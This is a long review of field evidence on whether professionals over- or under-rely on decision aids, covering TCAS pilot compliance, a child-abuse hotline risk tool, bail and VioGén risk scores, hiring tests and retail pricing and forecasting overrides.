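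American radar data support this. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, count a pilot as complying if the aircraft moves in the right direction at 400 feet per minute or more within 15 seconds, although advisories to climb or descend specify 1,500 feet per minute. They cite an earlier American study with a similar definition, which found compliance of 41% for climbs and 59% for descents. Under this easier standard, compliance was roughly twice the European figures for these advisories at eight seconds (22% and 25%), but still well below what the simulator results suggest.

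The simulator therefore seems to have overestimated compliance, but these figures don't show by how much because the two settings used different measures. The simulator figure of 96.6% is the share of advisory time spent in compliance, while the other measure is whether aircraft reached a certain speed by a deadline. European advisories to level off lasted about 28 seconds on average. If the simulator's lasted as long, pilots were out of compliance for only about one second, much less than the five seconds they are allowed for reacting. The simulator measure must have allowed for reaction time or included many advisories that the aircraft satisfied from the start. A proper comparison would require scoring both sets of flights in the same way, for the same types of advisory.

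Practice could also explain part of the difference. In the European data, an advisory occurred about once every 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years, while pilots in an experiment on traffic conflicts have good reason to expect one during the session. Advisories this rare are also unlikely to cause alert fatigue, so fatigue is a weaker explanation here than it is for drug alerts.

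### Were the pilots wrong not to comply?

American pilots may decline an advisory if they can clearly see the other aircraft and keep safely away from it, or if they think obeying would be dangerous. Londner and Moss cite an analysis that found that 51% of American advisories occur when the aircraft are already safely separated in height. Similarly, many European advisories to level off occur when two aircraft are heading for neighbouring flight levels, 1,000 feet apart, and one is climbing or descending so fast that TCAS projects a collision, although both would have levelled off at the right height.

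Pilots' responses seem to depend on the situation. Londner and Moss analysed 80,955 American encounters and found that the chance of a pilot responding to an advisory varied with, among other things, the distance to the other aircraft, whether the two were approaching parallel runways, and whether the advisory reversed the direction in which the aircraft was already moving. An earlier simulator study, *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997), also used approaches to parallel runways. Participants agreed with the alerting system significantly more often when its commands were consistent with their traffic display. People in simulators can therefore disobey an aid as well as follow it blindly, depending on whether they have other information that seems to contradict it.

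Sight of the other aircraft can't explain all of the non-compliance, because pilots also complied poorly at high altitude, where aircraft approach each other faster and are harder to spot. Above about 29,000 feet, European pilots followed only four of 28 instructions to climb within eight seconds. They also failed to follow, or flew against, more than half of the second advisories that strengthened or reversed the first. TCAS issues those when the first manoeuvre isn't working, so that is a bad time for pilots to use their own discretion. Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed each other with more vertical separation when pilots followed the advisories correctly. At least some of the non-compliance was therefore underreliance, though the radar data can't establish how much.

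Pilots report much better compliance than radar data show. According to EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a survey of 3,800 pilots led to an estimate that 15% of advisories are not followed, most often because the pilot could see the other aircraft. Only 6% of reported responses were in the opposite direction to the advisory, compared with 34% at eight seconds and 11% at 16 seconds in the radar data. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* notes that participation was voluntary and that earlier estimates of advisories not followed ranged from 1% to 35%. Pilots may have answered honestly without knowing that they had responded a few seconds late or too gently.

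### What accident reports can establish

Much of the public concern about automation in aviation comes from accidents, such as the 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 near Amsterdam, which the Dutch Safety Board investigated. A faulty altimeter gave a reading close to ground level while the aircraft was still well above it, so the automatic throttle cut the engines to idle as it would for a landing. The crew noticed the falling speed too late, and nine people died. The automatic throttle acts by itself, so it is not strictly a decision aid, but the crew's mistake resembles an omission error because nothing alerted them to the problem until the aircraft was about to stall.

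The aircraft's flight recorder showed that the same fault had occurred twice in the previous eight landings, and that both times the crew had noticed and added power themselves. Few people would have heard of those two landings if a later one had not ended in a crash. Accident reports start from a bad outcome, so most cases where people caught the aid's error never enter the record.

Accident investigations provide evidence of underreliance too. Allendoerfer and colleagues carried out their study after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006, in which controllers seemed to have missed an alert or failed to respond to it properly. The US National Transportation Safety Board had also cited 11 accident investigations between 2002 and 2006 in which it concluded that controllers had either missed an alert or not taken appropriate action.

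The FAA researchers suggested that desensitization might have contributed. But the investigations don't establish how often controllers mishandled serious alerts. Mishandling 11, for example, would be a failure rate of 50% if controllers had received 22 serious alerts in those years, but 0.1% if they had received 11,000. The investigations are also consistent with the FAA's own sample, in which no alert led to an operational error.

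Voluntary incident reports include less serious events, but they have the same limitation. *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring* analysed 200 reports submitted by aviation staff to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and 187 (93.5%) involved inadequate monitoring of the aircraft's path. The researchers had selected the reports for containing monitoring errors, so this percentage doesn't measure how often crews monitor badly. Such a collection can show which errors tend to occur together and at what stage of a flight, but not how often crews using an automated system make them.

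Accident and incident reports are most useful for identifying what can go wrong. They confirm that professionals sometimes fail to notice automation errors, as Mosier's and Skitka's experiments would predict, and sometimes fail to act on a correct warning. To estimate how often either mistake happens, researchers need records that include uneventful flights.

### False terrain warnings from false satellite signals

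Since late 2023, aircraft flying near conflict zones have often received fake satellite navigation signals, which is known as spoofing. The signals can make an aircraft's computers place it many miles from its true position. One affected system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground and warns the crew to pull up if a mountain lies ahead. If the position is false, the system can give this warning when no mountain is nearby.

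These false alarms provide an unplanned test of the cry-wolf effect, in some ways a better one than the comparison of control centres. Their cause is outside the aircraft, and some crews get many of them while others, flying the same type of aircraft on different routes, get hardly any. If the laboratory finding holds, the crews who have had many false warnings should respond to a real one more slowly or less often than the others.

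Pilots have reported such warnings and worried that colleagues may hesitate when one is real. These reports are a useful sign of danger, but they are evidence of what pilots expect rather than what they do. The false fire warning and the TCAS survey both give reason to doubt that pilots' behavior will match their expectations. Measurements of that behavior would have to come from flight recorders, which store when a warning occurred and how the aircraft moved afterwards.

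Researchers would also have to separate sensible dismissals from dangerous ones. A crew cruising at 35,000 feet can safely ignore a warning about a mountain, because no mountain is that high. If crews ignore most spoofed warnings at cruising altitude, the overall response rate will fall steeply even though safety hasn't changed. To test whether false warnings make crews less safe, researchers would need to compare crews' responses to genuine low-altitude warnings before and after repeated exposure to false ones, and include crews who had no such exposure. Genuine warnings are rare, so detecting a change may take data from many airlines.

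Controllers coped with false alerts because they could see the traffic for themselves. Pilots approaching an airport in clear daylight can similarly check an alert by looking out of the window. At night or in cloud they can't see the ground, and spoofing may have corrupted the map display as well. This suggests that if pilots do respond less to alerts, the change would appear first on those approaches.

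## Do judges, child protection workers and police follow risk scores?

A judge can't check a risk score the way an air traffic controller can check a conflict alert against the radar screen, because the score concerns what a defendant may do over the coming months. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks such as diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer at the time, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of people's behaviour. If that pattern carries over to public agencies, officials should be more inclined to reject risk scores than to follow them.

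### What the experiments predict

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc used vignettes to test how people treat algorithmic advice in public decisions. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no sign that participants deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert. This result doesn't rule out that participants followed both sources too often.

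In a second experiment, participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, again whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. They did not find it in a third experiment with 1,345 civil servants, run shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

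*‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. Officers who follow advice only when they already agree with it would often have acted the same way without it, so if police behave like this on duty, risk scores should change few of their decisions.

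De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite other research, which predicts that people given a score will still make worse decisions than if they had simply followed it, and may use it in ways that widen racial gaps. If the first prediction is right, officials who override a score will usually make the decision worse.

### Wrong scores on a child abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners at a child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses records such as past welfare cases and criminal history to estimate, for each child, the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home and the risk that someone will report the family again. The screener sees one score from 1 to 20, the highest for any child in the family on either risk. If any child scores 18 or more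 for removal, the tool labels an investigation mandatory, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

For a time, a software fault made some of the tool's database queries return zeros where the records held other values. Some scores were therefore too low and others too high, though most were correct or nearly so. The county disclosed the fault, and the researchers could later recompute the scores that screeners should have seen.

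This comes close to a field experiment with planted errors, which would be unethical to run on decisions about real children. Screeners worked with wrong scores in the ordinary course of their job, and researchers could tell afterwards which scores were wrong. Unlike in an experiment, the wrong scores were not randomly assigned to families.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions made between January 2015 and July 2016, before the county began using the tool, with later decisions up to December 2017. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

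The screeners did use the tool, and they changed which families they sent for investigation. Among families whose correct score made an investigation mandatory, the share they sent rose from 58% to 71% after the tool was introduced. The overall share of reports they sent stayed at about 45%, probably because the county lacked the resources to investigate more.

But screeners did not always follow the tool. When it labelled an investigation mandatory, they ordered one 66% of the time, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override the label. When the label was wrong, they ordered an investigation 57% of the time.

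Although that 57% is close to the nearly two-thirds of false alerts that students followed in Lyell's experiment, the label itself probably caused far fewer commission errors than the figure suggests. Screeners investigated 45% of all reports, and the families with wrong labels were probably riskier than average, because most wrong scores were close to the right ones. Screeners would therefore have investigated many of these families without the tool.

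Screeners were better at catching scores that were too low, as the reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15 show:

| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Reports sent for investigation | Investigations that led to services for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Should have been higher | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

If screeners had relied on the displayed score alone, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate. Judging by the last column, the extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, but the same family history that alarmed the screeners may also have influenced the social workers who decided on services.

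This evidence therefore gives little support to the laboratory claim that people miss what an aid does not flag. One reason may be that a screener has to decide what to do with every call, whatever the score. The students in Skitka's cockpit experiment, by contrast, could miss an event by not looking at a gauge.

Scores that were too high seem to have misled screeners more than scores that were too low. Except at the top of the scale, there was much less sign that screeners noticed inflated scores, so they probably investigated some families because of the fault. Taib and colleagues found the opposite among experienced mammogram readers, who coped with the AI's false marks but overlooked cancers it had missed.

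### What let screeners notice

The screeners still heard what the caller said, and they could search the county's records, which held the correct history even while the tool was using zeros. They had also learned to do the job without a score, so they knew how to read those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Their study can't show this, so it doesn't test the claim that novices defer more.

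The tool gave no reasons for its scores. If it had shown its inputs, a screener might have seen "no previous cases" listed for a family with a long history and noticed the fault. But another screener might have believed the display and not searched the records.

Among families whose correct score made an investigation mandatory, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as a sign that the low scores had no effect. But the share investigated in this group had risen by 13 percentage points, from 58%, since the tool was introduced. If seeing a high score caused that rise, families with a wrongly low score should have been investigated at close to the old rate. Two possible explanations are that having the tool prompted screeners to search the records more thoroughly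 for everyone, or that the scoring fault mostly affected families whose problems were obvious from the call.

The recomputed scores may also make the screeners look more perceptive than they were. Some mismatches arose because information about the adults in a case changed later, for instance when staff identified a different person as the abuser. If an investigation uncovered facts that raised the recomputed score, the original score would look too low even if the screener had noticed nothing wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected scores less than the fault did, but they don't report how much of the pattern would remain without these changes.

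Judges in Maryland also received wrong sentencing recommendations, caused by human error. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of the Maryland study, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly light ones for violent offences. Allegheny's screeners were better at correcting errors that would have left a child unprotected. Both groups caught errors in one direction more often than in the other, so a single rate of following wrong advice would not describe either group well.

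### Do recommendations change what judges do?

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite two studies of pretrial risk scores. One found no effect on the number of people in jail, and the other found a much smaller fall than the sharp, permanent one that supporters had expected. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute these results largely to differences in how closely judges follow the scores. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, similarly concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

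The results of the randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, are consistent with this, because seeing the risk score changed few of the judge's decisions. In early data from the trial, Imai and Jiang also found hints that the score made the judge more lenient towards women whatever their risk, and stricter towards men with high scores. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

The Dane County judge's departures from the score were not necessarily mistakes. Imai and Jiang calculate that the score's recommendations may be too severe unless a county puts great weight on preventing missed court dates and new crimes. Someone more concerned with avoiding unnecessary bail might therefore consider the judge's lenient departures correct. Ben-Michael and colleagues also explain that the choice between cash bail and release on a signature doesn't determine whether a person goes free,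 because some people can pay. So a change in the judge's decisions might not change who stays in jail.

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in Kentucky in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation of lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. This looks much larger than the effect in Wisconsin, but advice is most likely to change decisions in marginal cases.

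McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions although the predictions of risk had stayed the same. Albright's results are consistent with recommendations making mistakes less damaging for judges. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official advice was to be lenient. A judge who follows the advice for this reason may be as confident in their own judgement as before. Experiments like those on algorithm aversion would miss this motive because their participants did not have to answer to the public.

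Evidence from Kentucky also provides some support for selective adherence. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2023) found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues, summarizing this research, give two reasons. Judges in whiter counties complied more, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. Only the second reason resembles the vignette result, because the first could widen the gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike.

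In Allegheny County, by contrast, screeners investigated more of the families with mandatory scores after the tool arrived. The increase occurred for both Black and white children and was slightly larger for white children. The field evidence on selective adherence is therefore mixed, as are the experimental results.

### Do the overrides help?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured the quality of overrides in bail decisions. They developed a method that works even though nobody learns what detained defendants would have done if released. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the data came from one American city and began in October 2016.

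In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, 20 of whom would miss court or commit a crime if released. A judge who overrides the algorithm at random by detaining 10 of the 100 will, on average, detain two of those 20 and eight who would have done neither. A judge with useful extra information, such as a threat that a defendant made in the courtroom, might detain six of the 20 and only four others.

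The study supports the laboratory prediction that people with a score do worse than the score alone. Most of the judges relied too little on the algorithm, at least if the aim was to prevent misconduct before trial. Some may have had other aims, such as keeping a parent at home with young children, and decisions made for those reasons would look worse if judged only by misconduct.

This finding is compatible with the success of Allegheny's screeners because the two studies used different standards. De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly asked whether screeners' decisions matched the score the tool should have shown. Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges could improve on an algorithm's recommendations. People may be able to tell when an algorithm is using the wrong facts about a family, yet be unable to improve on its recommendations when the facts are right. The Allegheny study is therefore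 good evidence for keeping a person in the process in case of faults, but weak evidence that this person's overrides will help when the tool is working properly.

### Spanish police and the 95% figure

Spanish police seem to override their risk tool, VioGén, far less often. The Interior Ministry introduced it in 2007 to estimate whether a woman who has reported violence by a current or former male partner will suffer more of it. A police officer fills in a questionnaire about the violence, the man, and the woman's circumstances, and the software assigns a risk level. The officer can raise that level but not lower it.

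Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers keep the risk level the system assigns in 95% of cases, and concludes that they are delegating the decision to it. A 2018 article by Interior Ministry staff and academics, González Álvarez, López Ossorio and colleagues' *Integral Monitoring System in Cases of Gender Violence*, gives the same rate. Both works cite a 2014 doctoral thesis by Zurita, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also dates the figure to a 2014 study. The figure is therefore a single old measurement, and the ministry has revised the system's questionnaire several times since.

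Even if the figure is still right, it doesn't establish overreliance. Officers can't lower a level, so those who think it is too high have to leave it unchanged. If that rule already applied in 2014, and as many officers wanted to lower the level as raised it, they actually agreed with the level about 90% of the time.

Officers can also influence the risk level without overriding it, because they answer the questions that produce it. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, reports that two police officers thought nearly every item required some judgement, such as whether a man's jealousy was excessive. The current rules, set out in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), give officers up to 72 hours to redo the initial questionnaire, as often as necessary, before sending the final version to the court. An officer who thinks the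 first result is too low could reconsider the doubtful answers and get a higher one. The records would then show that the officer agreed with the final level, although the officer had in effect overruled the first. There is no evidence on how often this happens.

However, officers could have raised the level in most cases, since 94% of active cases in 2015 were at the two lowest levels, according to Eticas. A low level also doesn't mean that a woman is safe. Martínez Garay describes a study of 7,147 complaints in which about 9% of women in the lower-risk group reported new violence within 10 months, compared with 17% in the higher-risk group.

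It is hard to tell from outcomes whether officers should have raised more risk levels, because police protection changes those outcomes. In the same study, 13.6% of women with protection suffered new violence, compared with 38.7% of a group of 194 women whose protection had ended. That group was small, and every woman in it had made a new complaint to enter it, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much protection helps.

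The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the Spanish government has not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén works and has refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit. Martínez Garay adds that there is no public information about the risk levels VioGén gave women whose partners later killed them. The killings alone don't show how often officers had reason to raise a low rating.

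Eticas cites an observation from 2020 that officers relied more on the automatic level when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their work. This gives some indirect support to the laboratory claim about workload. But Eticas reports no override rates for the periods before and during the pandemic, and the pandemic may have changed the kinds of cases that police saw.

### Do defaults and blame explain the contrast?

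VioGén fills in a risk level for the officer to confirm, so an officer who changes nothing accepts the default. Raising the level creates work for the police, because each level brings compulsory protection measures and its own deadline for reassessment. After the first follow-up, officers must reassess a medium-risk case within 30 days, a high-risk case within seven days and an extreme-risk case within 72 hours. Busy officers might keep the automatic level just to avoid this extra work, whatever they think of the algorithm.

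Officers may also feel safer from blame if they keep the tool's risk level. The current rules make the officer responsible for the final decision, but Eticas found it unclear who was responsible in practice. An officer who raised the level would have to justify the extra resources, while one who kept it could say that the official tool had assessed the case. Albright suggests that Kentucky's recommendations gave judges the same protection.

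The Allegheny evidence suggests that defaults are not a full explanation. Screeners there overrode a third of the mandatory labels, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so, which is arguably a greater obstacle than VioGén's. This may be because a screener has heard a call whose content the score doesn't include, whereas a Spanish officer has just entered much of the available evidence into VioGén and has less other information that could justify a different answer.

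A change to an American immigration detention tool gives better evidence of the recommendations' influence, because the recommendations changed much more than the officers' task did. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that the tool stopped recommending release in June 2017. The officers' override rate then rose only slightly, although they would probably have overridden many more recommendations to detain if they had been judging each case for themselves. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

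This is much closer to the obedience that automation bias predicts than anything in Allegheny. But officers may have followed the change because they took it for a new policy from above, not because they believed the people they assessed had become more dangerous. The supervisors' reversals make this more plausible, since an officer whose release decisions keep being reversed has little reason to keep making them.

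Judges are more independent than these officers, but public blame affects them too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The judges' knowledge of the algorithm is unlikely to have changed so much in a few weeks and then changed back, so fear of criticism is a better explanation.

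De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an experiment in which holding people accountable to others reduced automation bias, and suggest that this could matter for elected judges. The election result shows no such benefit. Before an election, a judge mainly has to fear the public reaction to a crime by someone they released, because voters rarely hear about people who stayed in jail but would have caused no harm. This gives the judge much more reason to accept advice to detain than to check whether it is right.

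The ministry could use its revisions of VioGén to test whether Spanish officers behave in the same way. When a new version gives similar cases a lower risk level, officers who judge the cases for themselves should raise the level more often. If they still kept 95% of the lowered levels, that would be much stronger evidence of deference than the 95% figure alone.

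## Do managers and staff follow pricing, stocking and hiring algorithms?

Companies can judge whether overriding an algorithm helped more easily than courts or police forces can, because companies aim to make money and they measure it. A retailer's records can show the price an algorithm recommended, the price the manager chose and what the product then earned, for thousands of decisions. One retailer has let researchers block managers' overrides at random to measure the effect on profits.

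The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled suggest that people reject too much good advice from an AI that is better at the task than they are. If the same happens in companies, these records should show that overrides lose money on average.

### Overruling a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited people for a simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half of the workers who left had done so within 99 days, so the firms wanted people who would stay. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but recruiters could still hire whomever they preferred. Locations adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare similar workers hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

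Recruiters often made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. Some recruiters had more green applicants to choose from than others, so the researchers adjusted for this:

exception rate = exceptions made / largest number of exceptions possible

Suppose a recruiter has 10 green and 10 yellow applicants and hires four greens and one yellow. Six greens remain unhired, so the yellow hire counts as six exceptions. Hiring five yellows would have produced 5 × 10 = 50 exceptions, so the exception rate is 6/50, or 12%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

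When a recruiter's exception rate was about 10 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, the people they hired stayed about 6% less long. If recruiters made exceptions only when they had learned something useful in an interview, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people. The researchers also followed applicants whom a recruiter passed over one month and hired later. Greens passed over for reds stayed 14% longer than those reds, and yellows passed over for reds stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed only 4% longer than those yellows, a difference that could be due to chance.

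The records contain hires but not job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green had declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. This error is less likely where there were at least as many greens as jobs, and the result held there too. Recruiters might also have accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster work. The firms supplied output per hour for a quarter of workers, and those data show no sign that exceptions raised it. On average, the recruiters seem to have underrelied on the test. They generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

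### When the manager knows something the system doesn't

The usual reason for letting managers override an algorithm is that they may have private information, meaning relevant facts missing from the system's data. Suppose a shop's software orders 100 bottles of a drink every Saturday. The shop makes $1 on each bottle it sells and loses 50 cents on each one left over. One week the manager sees posters for a street festival, orders 180 bottles and sells them all. The shop makes $180 instead of the $100 it would have made with the software's order.

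But the manager also worries about running out, and orders 120 bottles on ordinary Saturdays when customers want only 100. Each of those days leaves 20 bottles unsold and costs the shop $10. Over ten Saturdays, the overrides have this effect:

| | Software's order | Manager's order | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One festival Saturday | 100 | 180 | +$80 |
| Nine ordinary Saturdays | 100 each | 120 each | −$90 |
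| All ten | | | −$10 |

The manager knows something useful but still loses money overall. A study of average profits would correctly find that the overrides lost money, but a company that banned them would also give up the $80 from the festival.

Measuring accuracy instead of profit can give a different answer. Forecasters often add up squared errors, which makes one big miss count for more than several small ones. The software's total is 80² = 6,400, all from the festival, and the manager's is 9 × 20² = 3,600. The manager is therefore the better forecaster by this measure, even though the shop earns less with the manager's forecasts.

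### Where overrides made or lost money

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha tested merchants' overrides of a data tool at a car-parts retailer. For each part, the experiment randomly assigned stores to follow either the tool or the merchant. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones. This fits the idea that merchants have private information, because a new part has little sales history for a tool to use, while a merchant may know which cars will soon need it.

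A later experiment in the same industry found the opposite average effect. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports that merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the algorithm. Here the merchants adjusted the demand forecast, and the algorithm then used it to calculate how much to stock. Perhaps merchants are better at judging what will sell than at turning that judgement into stock levels. But neither experiment randomly assigned merchants to one kind of override or the other, so the results may differ for another reason.

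Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants, who changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products. That rate is nearly identical to the pooled override rate for drug alerts, but here overriding produced a net gain. The fifth of products with the highest profit margins in the previous year produced 97% of that gain, while changes to some low-margin products clearly lost money. Merchants changed the forecasts for high-margin and low-margin products about equally often, so they may have put more thought into the changes when more money was at stake.

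The appendix also separates useful information from noise:

change in variance of forecast errors = variance of adjustments + 2 × covariance of adjustments with the algorithm's errors

The first term is always positive, because adjusting forecasts adds noise. The second is negative if merchants tend to raise forecasts that are too low and lower those that are too high, as the shop manager did for the festival. At the car-parts retailer, the sum was 2,361 − (2 × 2,065), or about −1,770, so the merchants' information reduced the error more than their noise increased it. If the information had reduced the error by only half as much, their adjustments would have made the forecasts worse.

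Evidence from other companies is less favourable to adjusting forecasts. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically helped for only just over half of products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering it usually helped, especially when the change was large. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that overrides helped when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but could do harm when managers faced pressure from others or had incentives that differed from the company's.

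### Blocking the worst discounts

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tried to predict which overrides would be valuable and which would be costly at Zalando, a European online fashion shop. An algorithm sets the discount on each product in each country, and managers can lower the price further. Managers follow fashion closely and may notice a trend before it appears in the sales data. But their discount applies in every country, even where the product is selling well.

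The first experiment included only the half of managers' discounts that the company's own forecasts ranked worst for profit margins. For 15 days, the researchers blocked a random selection of these discounts without telling the managers. Blocking them raised prices by 30%, cut sales by 65% and increased profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is probably so large because these products earned little to begin with. One of the two groups that the researchers compared was losing money with the managers' discounts in place.

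In the second experiment, which covered about 650,000 products, the researchers blocked discounts regardless of their predicted quality. Revenue from the products that managers had wanted to discount fell by 38%, but profit did not change significantly. Blocking the better-ranked half of the discounts reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to increase profit, as in the first experiment, but this time the increase was not statistically significant.

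Managers at Zalando therefore sometimes added value and sometimes destroyed it, and a fairly simple forecast could partly predict which. The experiments may have been too short to settle the effect on profit, because the second lasted only 13 days and a shop that refuses a discount today may need a bigger one later to clear the stock.

### Old habits and extra effort

Experiments on profits don't explain why managers override algorithms, but records from the fashion chain Zara give more insight. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied the Zara managers who set clearance prices for whole countries. They had traditionally cut a price when the remaining stock looked unlikely to sell out before the sale ended. The new algorithm was designed to maximize revenue instead, which can mean leaving some stock unsold.

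In the winter of 2010, managers followed 61.0% of the pricing algorithm's recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% where franchises ran them. They often cut a price that the algorithm had recommended leaving alone. They were also more likely to depart from the advice when stock was selling slowly, as they would if they were still using the old rule. Pay doesn't easily explain these departures, because the managers' bonuses and the algorithm's goal were both based on revenue.

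The number of prices to set had opposite effects on the two groups. With each extra price category in a product group, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to reject a recommendation, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. The laboratory claim that a heavier workload makes people defer more to algorithms therefore fits only the franchises, where the evidence was weaker. A busy person can save effort by accepting the algorithm's answer or by using a familiar rule.

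Zara then showed managers the revenue measure that the algorithm was designed to maximise, which made no clear difference. When the company added the previous year's figure for comparison, franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 points relative to managers of Zara's own stores. Zara did not assign the change at random, so something else may have affected the franchises at the same time. If the display was responsible, many of the earlier rejections came from managers focusing on the wrong measure rather than from a lasting distrust of algorithms.

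Store managers in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on automatic restocking, also departed from the system's advice, both by delaying orders it recommended and by rushing to order when it recommended nothing.

People sometimes depart from an algorithm's instructions because the instructions are hard to follow. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied warehouse workers at the Chinese company Alibaba, where an algorithm chose a box for each order and generated packing instructions. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing. Some had a better solution than the algorithm's, while others found the instructions hard to carry out, as might happen when the items only just fit the box.

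The researchers wrote a new algorithm that predicted when a worker would switch to a larger box and adjusted the instructions in advance. In a randomized trial, this reduced switching from 29.5% to 23.8% of the packages it targeted and cut packing time for those packages by 4.5%. Workers may have switched less because the new instructions were closer to what they would have done anyway, rather than because they trusted the algorithm more.

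### Do staff turn against an algorithm after it makes a mistake?

In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. To test for the same effect in a company, researchers would need to track individual managers and check whether they rejected more advice after a recommendation turned out badly. The studies here show that staff are often reluctant to follow algorithms, but offer little evidence that visible mistakes are the cause.

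At Zara, longer use of the algorithm went with higher adherence, if anything, even though it gave managers more chances to see the algorithm fail. In the simplest analysis, adherence was 1.3 points higher for each additional sale in which a country had used the algorithm, but countries that adopted it early may have differed in other ways. The benefit of the hiring test also grew over time, which suggests that recruiters were learning to use it. But Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite an electronics company whose experts were still overriding more than 80% of stock recommendations a year after the system arrived.

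A study of restaurant inspectors shows why researchers shouldn't assume that people who reject an algorithm's advice dislike algorithms. In *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) evaluated a city department that gave its inspectors lists of restaurants to visit, drawn partly from the inspectors' own rankings and partly from two algorithms. According to a 2022 draft by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, the algorithms found restaurants with over 50% more violations than the inspectors' rankings did. The algorithm that only averaged past violations did nearly as well as the one that also used data from the review site Yelp.

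Inspectors were half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices as their own, but the department had not told them that an algorithm was involved. They seem to have rejected restaurants that didn't match their own ideas of what a risky one looks like. The researchers found little evidence that the inspectors did better at shortening their journeys, catching up on overdue visits, or concentrating on serious violations or popular restaurants. This supports the laboratory prediction about underreliance, since the inspectors had a better ranking available and lost much of its benefit.

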